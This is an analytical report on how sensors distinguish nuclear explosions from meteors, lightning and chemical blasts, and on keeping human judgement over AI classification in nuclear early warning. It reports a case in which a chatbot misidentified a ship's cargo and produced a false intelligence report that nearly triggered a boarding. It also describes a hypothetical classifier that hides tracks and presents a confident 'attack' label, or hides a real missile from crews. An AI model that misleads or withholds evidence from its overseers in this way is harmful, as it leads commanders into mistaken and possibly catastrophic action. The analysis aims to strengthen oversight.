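The Ohio meteor exploded with the energy of about 250 tons of TNT on the morning of 17 March 2026, during a war between the United States and Iran. According to India TV's *Loud boom and panic in US as meteor explodes mid-air*, many people initially feared an explosion connected with the war, and some suspected sabotage or a military strike. NASA then confirmed that it was a meteor. There is no report that warning crews or commanders made the same mistake.

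On 30 May, another meteor broke up about 64 km above New England with the energy of 300 tons of TNT. The civilian weather satellite GOES-19 recorded the flash with an instrument designed to map lightning. A map of its data appeared on social media the same day, with a comment that the flash was typical of a meteor.

David (2026), in *Planetary Defense*, describes how US government sensors and the lightning instruments on two civilian satellites, one American and one European, recorded a fireball off Argentina. Governments without warning satellites can use such lightning instruments to check a suspicious flash without the Pentagon having to release secret data. But these two satellites view the Americas, Europe and Africa, so they would have been of little use for a flash over Delhi.

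### Lightning

Lightning is by far the most common of these events, with about 45 flashes a second worldwide. It triggered many of the false detections on the Vela satellites, and in the 1970s researchers used Vela records to identify "superbolts", strokes at least 100 times brighter than ordinary lightning. The brightest briefly radiate trillions of watts. A 1-kiloton bomb reaches about 13 trillion watts at its second peak, according to a formula in Glasstone and Dolan's handbook. If a detector relied on brightness alone, a threshold high enough to exclude every stroke could therefore miss small bombs.

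The bright light of a single lightning stroke usually fades within about a millisecond, although scattering in cloud can stretch it. The second pulse of light from a 1-kiloton nuclear explosion is still getting brighter after 40 milliseconds. A superbolt therefore releases far less light in total than a bomb, even if it is almost as bright at its peak.

Lightning can also produce two peaks, because one flash often contains several strokes a few tens of milliseconds apart. If two strokes were 40 milliseconds apart, the second peak would come at about the right time for a 1-kiloton bomb. But each stroke produces a short spike, not the long second pulse of a nuclear explosion. A program that checked the whole curve should therefore be able to tell them apart, but one that only counted peaks and measured the time between them could mistake lightning for a nuclear explosion.

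Radio signals can also help distinguish a bomb from lightning. A bomb's gamma rays produce an electromagnetic pulse that rises within billionths of a second. The main radio pulse of a lightning stroke takes millionths of a second to rise, and weaker pulses precede it as the stroke moves through the air. The electrically charged upper atmosphere stretches out both signals on their way to a satellite, so software has to correct for this before comparing their shapes.

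A radio pulse that coincides with a flash of light is weak confirmation of a nuclear detonation unless the pulse also has the right shape. If a satellite can receive signals from half the world's lightning, a one-millisecond window will contain a lightning flash by chance about 2 per cent of the time. Software that checked thousands of harmless flashes of light for a simultaneous radio pulse would therefore find dozens of accidental matches.

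With a complete record, software can tell lightning from a bomb in less than a second. Networks of ground receivers also locate lightning in real time and could provide a check independent of the satellite. Lightning has often triggered sensors, but no authority is publicly known to have reported a lightning stroke as a nuclear explosion.

The Hunga eruption made it harder to treat lightning and volcanoes as separate problems, because its ash cloud produced the highest lightning rates ever observed. A satellite also detected a burst of gamma rays from one of the discharges. The eruption therefore produced a pressure wave, seismic waves, radio pulses and gamma rays. Because these signals had a common source, an officer would have been wrong to count them as four independent signs of a bomb, and the details of each would still have pointed to a volcano.

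### Chemical explosions: Beirut

Large chemical explosions are the closest match to small nuclear explosions at ground level. On 4 August 2020, about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate exploded in a warehouse in the port of Beirut, killing more than 200 people. The explosion produced a destructive shock wave and a huge cloud, and shook the ground. Its yield was close to that of the bomb that may have caused the 1979 Vela flash.

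*Yield estimation of the 2020 Beirut explosion* (Pilger, Gaebler and colleagues, 2021) used several kinds of public data to estimate the explosion's energy. A table in the paper also includes an estimate that other researchers made from 16 videos of the blast.

| Method | Estimate in kilotons |
|---|---|
| Body-wave magnitude | 0.13 to 0.34 |
| Modelling of ground motion up to 400 km away | 1.08 |
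| Infrasound period at three stations | 0.86 to 1.47 |
| Infrasound pressure, corrected for typical winds | 0.22 to 1.35 |
| Arrival of the blast wave in videos | 0.5, with an upper limit of 1.12 |
| Building damage in satellite radar images | 0.4 to 2 |
| Amount of ammonium nitrate | About 1.4 |

These estimates agree much better than those for Hunga, because the explosion was short and came from one place. The lowest range is a minimum, since an explosion on the surface puts little of its energy into the ground. The figure of 1.08 kilotons is not an independent result, because the team calculated it using a value for how strongly the explosion had stressed the ground, which they got by entering a yield of 1.1 kilotons into a formula.

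When the team replaced typical winds with a detailed analysis of the winds that day, the average infrasound estimate fell from 0.86 to 0.54 kilotons, and the stations still disagreed widely. The team's explanation is that the formula had been calibrated with typical winds. A later study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated the yield at around a kiloton, according to Chemistry World's *New analysis puts more accurate figure on size* (2021). *Just how big was the 2020 Beirut explosion?* (2021) reports the study's finding that water and other features near an explosion can change the blast, the tremors and the estimated yield. The researchers expect this to apply to nuclear explosions too.

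None of these methods can show whether an explosion was nuclear. But an ammonium nitrate explosion does not produce the double flash, electromagnetic pulse or fission products of a small atomic bomb.

Many people near the port were already filming a fire there before the explosion, and the Lebanese government soon named the cause. Without videos or local reports, investigators would have needed longer to identify it. The infrasound reached Tunisia and Germany after about two hours and Cape Verde after more than five and a half hours. Pilger and colleagues could locate the explosion only to within about 50 km from these signals, although seismic stations in the region gave a much better location.

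President Donald Trump did misjudge the event that evening, though not as a nuclear explosion. He said American generals seemed to think it was an attack with some kind of bomb. Defense officials told reporters they had seen no evidence of this, and the defense secretary said the next day that most people believed it was an accident. Trump spoke hours after the explosion, when the videos were already public and nobody was waiting for him to decide on retaliation.

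### Chemical explosions: Ryanggang

In September 2004, South Korean media reported a huge explosion in Ryanggang, a northern province of North Korea. The country had not yet tested a nuclear weapon. The reports described a large cloud in satellite pictures from 9 September, the anniversary of North Korea's founding. The site was in the mountains about 30 km from China, in an area with a ballistic missile base. Some reports mentioned a seismic signal from about the same time.

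Clouds from different kinds of explosions look much the same, so the missing signals were more informative. No neighbouring country reported radioactive material, which a nuclear explosion large enough to raise such a cloud should have released. A fully buried test might have released little, but it would not have raised the cloud, and it would have shaken the ground strongly, with a body-wave magnitude of about 4 to 4.5 for one kiloton.

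The US secretary of state, Colin Powell, said within days that there was no indication of a nuclear test. North Korea said workers had blown up a mountain for a hydroelectric project, and it took foreign diplomats to a dam site. South Korean officials later suggested that the cloud was natural. The cause remains uncertain, and there may have been no large explosion at the reported place. People may have mistaken an ordinary cloud and an unrelated tremor for a single event.

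No government is known to have classified the event as a nuclear test. Fears that it was one came mainly from its location and timing, and they took about a week to subside because foreigners could not inspect the site without North Korea's permission.

### Signals compared

The table compares these events with a nuclear explosion in the lower atmosphere. "None reported" means there is no public evidence of the signal, though it may still have occurred.

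| Event | Double flash | Electromagnetic pulse | Infrasound | Seismic waves | Radionuclides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion in the lower atmosphere | Yes | Yes, with a very fast rise | Yes | Yes, but weak for its size | Fission products |
| Hunga Tonga, 2022 | None reported | Radio pulses from lightning | Yes, worldwide | Yes, for about two hours | No fission products found |
| Chelyabinsk, 2013 | No, a moving light lasting seconds | None reported | Yes, worldwide | Weak | None reported |
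| Mediterranean bolide, 2002 | Flash, but its detailed record is not public | None reported | Not mentioned in reports of the time | None reported | None reported |
| Bright lightning | Sometimes two short spikes | Radio pulses with a slower rise | Only fairly close | Only very close | No fission products |
| Beirut, 2020 | None reported | None reported | Yes, to over 6,000 km | Yes | None reported |
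| Ryanggang, 2004 | None reported | None reported | None reported | Possibly | None reported |

Infrasound and seismic waves are the least useful signals for a quick decision because several harmless events produce both, and fission products arrive too late. Anyone with only minutes to decide must rely on the double flash and the electromagnetic pulse, which few countries have satellites to record.

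### Why a crisis makes one sensor insufficient

An event is hardest to classify when only one type of sensor detects it and it happens in a region where people already expect an attack. Worden's figure of about 30 flashes a year worldwide implies about a 2 per cent chance of one over India or Pakistan in any given month. Suppose the chance of a nuclear explosion there is 1 in 100,000 in a calm month and 1 in 100 in a severe crisis. If a sensor records a flash but not its shape, the probability that the flash is nuclear is about 1 in 2,000 in the calm month and 1 in 3 in the crisis.

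Suppose the system also has a radio sensor that detects the pulse from 95 per cent of nuclear explosions and wrongly reports one for 0.1 per cent of meteors. If it detects a pulse during the crisis, the probability of a nuclear explosion rises to 99.8 per cent. If it detects no pulse, the probability falls to about 2 per cent. Without this second sensor, the probability stays at 1 in 3, which is much too low to justify retaliation but high enough to justify preparing for it.

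A magnitude 4.3 earthquake struck Iran's Fars province on 3 March 2026, during the war, and social media users soon claimed that Iran had tested a nuclear weapon. The Hans India's *4.3 Magnitude Iran Quake Sparks Nuclear Test Speculation Online* reported that the seismic readings looked like those of a normal earthquake and that monitoring agencies had not reported a nuclear explosion.

Some public arguments against a test were weaker than that. Zee News' *Nuclear test or natural disaster?* repeated the view that the magnitude was too low for a sophisticated test. But a body-wave magnitude of 4.3 corresponds to roughly 0.6 to 3 kilotons, enough for a small nuclear test, by two formulas that Pilger and colleagues quote for well-buried explosions in Nevada and Kazakhstan. The reported depth of 10 km would rule out a bomb if it was measured, but earthquake catalogues often list 10 km by default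 when the data do not determine the depth. The shape of the seismic waves was better evidence, and specialists could examine it because many countries operate seismic stations and share their records.

A flash over the same province would have been harder to explain to the public, because the US military, which was fighting Iran, would probably have held the most detailed records. Iranian officials would have had little reason to trust an American statement that the flash was a meteor, and American officials might have doubted an Iranian denial of a test. Infrasound and air samples from the test-ban network could have supported either statement, but only hours or days later.

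## Whether human judgement can correct a machine's classification

Governments that bring AI into their nuclear systems usually promise that people will stay in control. Most of these promises concern the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a leader makes that decision based on a report, and by then software may already have classified a hot spot as a missile or a flash as a bomb. People later in the chain can correct such a mistake only if they have the evidence, time and skill to recognise it.

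### What governments have promised

The Biden administration made the broadest American commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Classifying a warning plausibly counts as "informing" that decision. But the review does not list which actions are critical, and a later administration can replace it.

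On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That wording leaves either country free to let software classify the warning on which the decision rests. A few weeks earlier, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, had similarly called for AI to support nuclear decisions but said it must never make them.

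In December 2024, Congress set a policy on AI in Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*. It says AI should not compromise the working of weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, or the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. These safeguards protect orders sent down the chain of command but do not cover early warnings. Lawmakers also described AI as an opportunity to strengthen the security of early-warning networks. They may have meant only protection against intruders, but Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, interprets it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning itself.

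The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, on 1 December 2025. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI. Its preamble lists automation bias and misleading outputs among the dangers. The resolution does not define control or oversight, and it is not legally binding.

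The countries the resolution was aimed at did not support it. In committee, 118 states voted in favour and nine against, while 44 abstained, according to the United Nations. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's objection that a related resolution could lead to centralised global control of the technology.

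| Commitment | What people must control | Does it cover classifying a warning? |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision | Arguably, as part of "informing" |
| France and Britain, as quoted in the UN resolution | Actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Arguably, for the same reason |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
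| US Congress, December 2024 | Carrying out the president's decision | No |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Command, control and communications systems | Yes, if these include early warning |

A country could claim to meet all these commitments and still leave the classification to software. Suppose a program hides the tracks it scores as false, combines the rest and labels the result an attack, with 97 per cent confidence. An operator releases the report, a commander endorses it and the president decides what to do. People make every decision after the software has classified the event, but none of them has examined the evidence behind the label. If the program instead hides a real missile, nobody receives a report to approve or reject.

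### What a person needs in order to disagree

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine did not alert them. In a warning centre, an error of commission would mean passing on a false alarm, and an error of omission would mean missing a launch.

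An officer who wants to disagree with a machine's classification needs some information that the machine did not supply. Suppose three officers check a warning, and each rejects nine out of ten false ones. If each has separate evidence, about one false warning in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all look at the same fused display, the second and third officers have little reason to doubt what the first accepted, so closer to one in ten gets through, and adding more officers would barely help. Petrov had separate information in 1983 because he could ask the operators watching the satellite's optical picture.

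Time also limits human correction, since a president may have only a few minutes to decide. But even with plenty of time, people may not correct the error. In Britain, a faulty Post Office accounting system, which did not use AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Managers trusted the system for years despite substantial evidence against it.

Operators can also lose skill if software takes over the routine cases. With a filter like Northrop Grumman's, they might get better practice from the harder tracks that remained, but they would see far fewer ordinary reflections. If the filter failed or crews had to switch it off, they would have to sort all the tracks themselves with less experience of doing so.

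### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice when deciding whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. Participants practised on five pictures and then did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. After most answers they received a recommendation, described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could then change their answer. They were also told whether the adviser had gone through extensive testing or was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct.

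Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated probability of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore lead people to rely on it more than none or a lot would. People also switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds.

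But switching does not by itself show bias, because the measure includes people who took good advice as well as those who took bad advice. Participants had also got only 53 per cent of the practice pictures right, where guessing would give 50 per cent, and someone who is guessing has a good reason to follow a well-tested adviser.

In a later experiment, *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured mistakes more directly. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier pictures, in which a careful person could check the answer.

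| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the trials analysed | 3.9 per cent | 9.0 per cent |
| Estimated probability of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3 per cent | 18.2 per cent |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of the trials analysed | 44.4 per cent | 45.1 per cent |

The second row is the most useful for judging how well a human check works. The first row is lower, apparently because it includes all the easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, about one cadet in 12 followed it (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1 per cent).

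Kahn and colleagues call the third row algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice because it comes from a machine. The figure of almost half does not measure how often people distrusted the AI. Judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may have kept their answers out of confidence rather than distrust.

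The cadets' training may explain why they made fewer mistakes than the public, but the experiment cannot show this. The cadets were already much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice pictures right against the public's 52 per cent, and they took the test three years later. The difference in mistakes remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, AI background, age and sex. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the average military, though he thought it showed the way forward.

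Cadets also switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 per cent of the time, against 4.6 per cent). The description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, but the "extensively tested" adviser in this experiment was wrong as often as the other one, so believing the description did not help. Trusting a certified classifier could likewise fail to help a warning crew when an event falls outside the classifier's tests.

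High accuracy can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Chatbots may also make people check less. Defense One describes research from the Wharton business school, published in January 2026, in which users spent less and less time checking a language model's answers and relied on it even when they knew it was wrong.

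None of these studies tested people on nuclear warning. A warning crew knows that nearly every track is false, which should make it more willing to reject an alarm than someone sorting pictures of aircraft. That willingness would not help if the software hid a real missile from the crew. The West Point experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants always gave their own answer before they saw any advice. Warning crews could also judge doubtful tracks before seeing the classifier's score, though this would take some extra time.

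### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can classify and engage targets automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* also describes a third incident, in which a Patriot battery wrongly tracked an American fighter, which then bombed the battery's radar. Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles in the same campaign, so two of the 11 objects they destroyed were friendly aircraft.

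According to the British military inquiry, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider airspace picture, which would probably have helped them recognise the aircraft. The inquiry also criticised their training, which had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms.

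The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, investigated Patriot's performance. According to MIT Technology Review, it found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had "performed very poorly" and that a battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone". SpaceNews reports that the panel concluded Patriot had too much autonomy, which probably contributed to the shootdowns. The panel wanted operators to have more involvement and control. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

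These weaknesses were more dangerous because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the invasion, or more than 4,000 for each missile that Patriots shot down. Even a very low rate of misclassification could cause Patriots to shoot down a few friendly aircraft.

More human control would not have prevented every accident of this kind, because people can reject accurate information from a machine. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft and that the crew rejected its output. The official investigation made the narrower finding that the system's data correctly showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code. Crew members under extreme stress believed it was descending towards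 them.

The causes of the Patriot case could also arise in a nuclear warning centre, which could lose its links to other sensors, train for the wrong events or come to trust a system that is nearly always right. The outcome is less applicable, because a Patriot crew could fire in self-defence without asking anyone, whereas an American nuclear warning must pass through several headquarters and the president. Those extra people are a safeguard as long as some of them have separate data.

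### The false report about a Chinese ship

A more recent case involved AI directly. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) reports that in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence report and found that it was wrong.

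An analyst at a special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. One source told Lillis and Cohen that the report "almost started a war". They could not learn what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

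CNN's account relies on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to the network's questions. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* repeats CNN's findings without independently confirming them. Four people described the planned interception, so it is fairly credible that the operation was under way. The claim about how close it came to a war rests on one source's opinion.

The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Military readers might have questioned a chatbot's answer, but they were used to trusting reports in the standard format. A fused missile report could gain credibility in the same way if it presented a tentative classification to commanders in the format of a confirmed one.

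People caught the mistake, which supports the case for human checks. But they had advantages that a missile warning crew would lack, since a ship moves slowly and officials could go back to the reporting behind the claim. A crew facing a comparable error might have only a few minutes and no document to reread. A chatbot that interprets a manifest also has little in common with a classifier that scores infrared tracks.

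Chatbot errors could most directly contribute to a false alarm through intelligence, which, according to Blair, NORAD weighed alongside satellite and radar data. If a chatbot generated false evidence that an enemy was preparing to attack, officers could start with a much higher estimate of the danger. They might then believe an alarm they would otherwise have dismissed.

### The case for AI as an adviser of restraint

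AI might also make a nuclear mistake less likely. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, argues that existing systems already process data quickly, so AI may add little there. He thinks it would be better used to help frightened decision-makers doubt an alarm. He proposes an algorithm, trained on past false alarms, that would look for evidence that an attack is not happening and show it to them while everything else on their screens points to war.

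The history of false alarms gives this idea some support, because in several cases the explanation existed but did not reach the right person in time. A program could have compared the falling rocket body of October 1979 with the satellite catalogue. In June 1980, it could have detected that different command posts were receiving different numbers. Before the Norwegian launch of 1995, it could have displayed the launch notice on the radar crew's screen. It could also calculate where sunlight is likely to reflect off cloud towards a satellite, so that a tired officer would not have to remember to ask.

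Software can also monitor sensors for faults. A detector that slowly becomes noisier may seem normal to the staff on each shift, but a program that compares months of data can find the change. It can also test thousands of channels at once and flag any whose readings differ from those of neighbouring channels. People are poor at this monitoring, so refusing to automate it would also carry a safety risk.

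On Blair's timetable, satellites detect a missile after one minute and the warning teams report after four. If software reduced those three minutes to a few seconds, leaders would have nearly three more minutes to question the sensor sites or call the other side. But the warning would remain unconfirmed during that time, because ground radars would detect nothing until minute 10 at the earliest. The extra time would be valuable if leaders used it to ask questions, but harmful if planners used it to schedule an earlier launch instead.

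The training data are the weakest part of Sankaran's proposal. There are perhaps a dozen well-documented false alarms, nearly all with different causes, and no real attack to compare them with. An algorithm that classified every alarm as false would have a perfect record so far but would give an officer no useful information. A specific explanation, such as "This object matches a rocket body due to re-enter today", is more useful than "92 per cent likely to be false" because an officer could check it.

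Many of these checks do not need machine learning. Looking up a launch notice or comparing two numbers is ordinary programming, which engineers can test more thoroughly. An adviser that urges restraint could also be wrong about a real attack, and an enemy might try to supply it with innocent explanations. Bad advice to wait would be less dangerous for a country whose submarines would survive an attack than for one that fears losing all its weapons.

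### Safeguards in the design

Showing a separate classification for each type of sensor would do the most to preserve a human check. The display would show one result from infrared data, one from radar data and one from both combined, with separate programs producing the first two. Officers could then trace a classification to its source while still using the combined result. If infrared and radar disagreed when both should detect a missile, crews would have to telephone the sites before passing the report on. This safeguard would fail if both programs depended on the same faulty computer, so at least one command post would need to receive data by another route.

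Displayed uncertainty is less dependable, since people may ignore or misunderstand it. The public in the West Point comparison barely reacted to whether an adviser was well tested. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which simplistic or demanding explanations of a machine's answer increased misplaced trust, while designs that made users check the answer worked better. A display could show that three of the last 1,000 tracks with this score were missiles, which is easier to interpret than a confidence score alone. For a large nuclear attack, there would be no past cases to count, and the display should show that instead of an invented percentage.

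A classifier also needs an output for events that match none of the known classes. The Los Alamos program described earlier has such an output for explosions. Some ordinary events would fall into this category by mistake. If 1 per cent of 6,500 monthly events did, crews would have about 65 extra cases a month, or two a day, which seems manageable. At 5 per cent there would be about 11 a day, and operators might start dismissing them. Software must send these events to a person and never treat them as harmless, because a real attack might look unlike anything in the archive.

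### Tests, trials and outside reviews

Engineers can replay past false alarms to see whether a new system repeats them. With so few cases, developers could easily tune the software to pass. A better test would vary the details, such as the sun's position or which circuit fails, and keep some cases secret from the developers.

The test should include the crew as well as the software, because a classifier's mistake matters most if people accept it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that crews accept fewer than one wrong classification in 100, testers would need about 300 trials with no acceptances. Twenty crews could do 15 each. Crews who expect a trick may be more alert, so testers would have to mix the wrong classifications into long, ordinary sessions. They must also use separate equipment, because a simulated attack run on live equipment caused the false alarm of November 1979.

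Running new software alongside the old system avoids some of this artificiality. The new program classifies real data while crews keep using the old one, and engineers compare the results. Test-ban analysts use NET-VISA alongside an older program in a similar way. The Missile Warning Center counted about 320 missile events a month, so a year's trial would include roughly 3,800. If the new program missed none, engineers could rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a miss rate above about one in 1,300, but they would still know little about how it would perform in an intercontinental attack.

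A trial of one program can also miss problems that arise between systems, such as a chatbot's report changing how officers interpret a satellite track. Isabelle Williams's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, proposes wider reviews for this reason. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent examination of whether a country's nuclear systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct them periodically and to include AI in intelligence, cyber operations and decision support. She argues that human control means little if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments or have no time to decide without them.

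Outside review has a precedent in the United States, where a commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, reviewed nuclear safeguards in the early 1990s. Odom had called for an outside investigation of the warning system a decade earlier. Reviewers can examine classified equipment that academics cannot see, and a review requires no agreement with a rival. But a government can choose friendly reviewers, keep the findings secret and ignore the advice. Reviewers would need the authority to test crews by giving them wrong classifications, and to trace a finished warning back to its sensor data.
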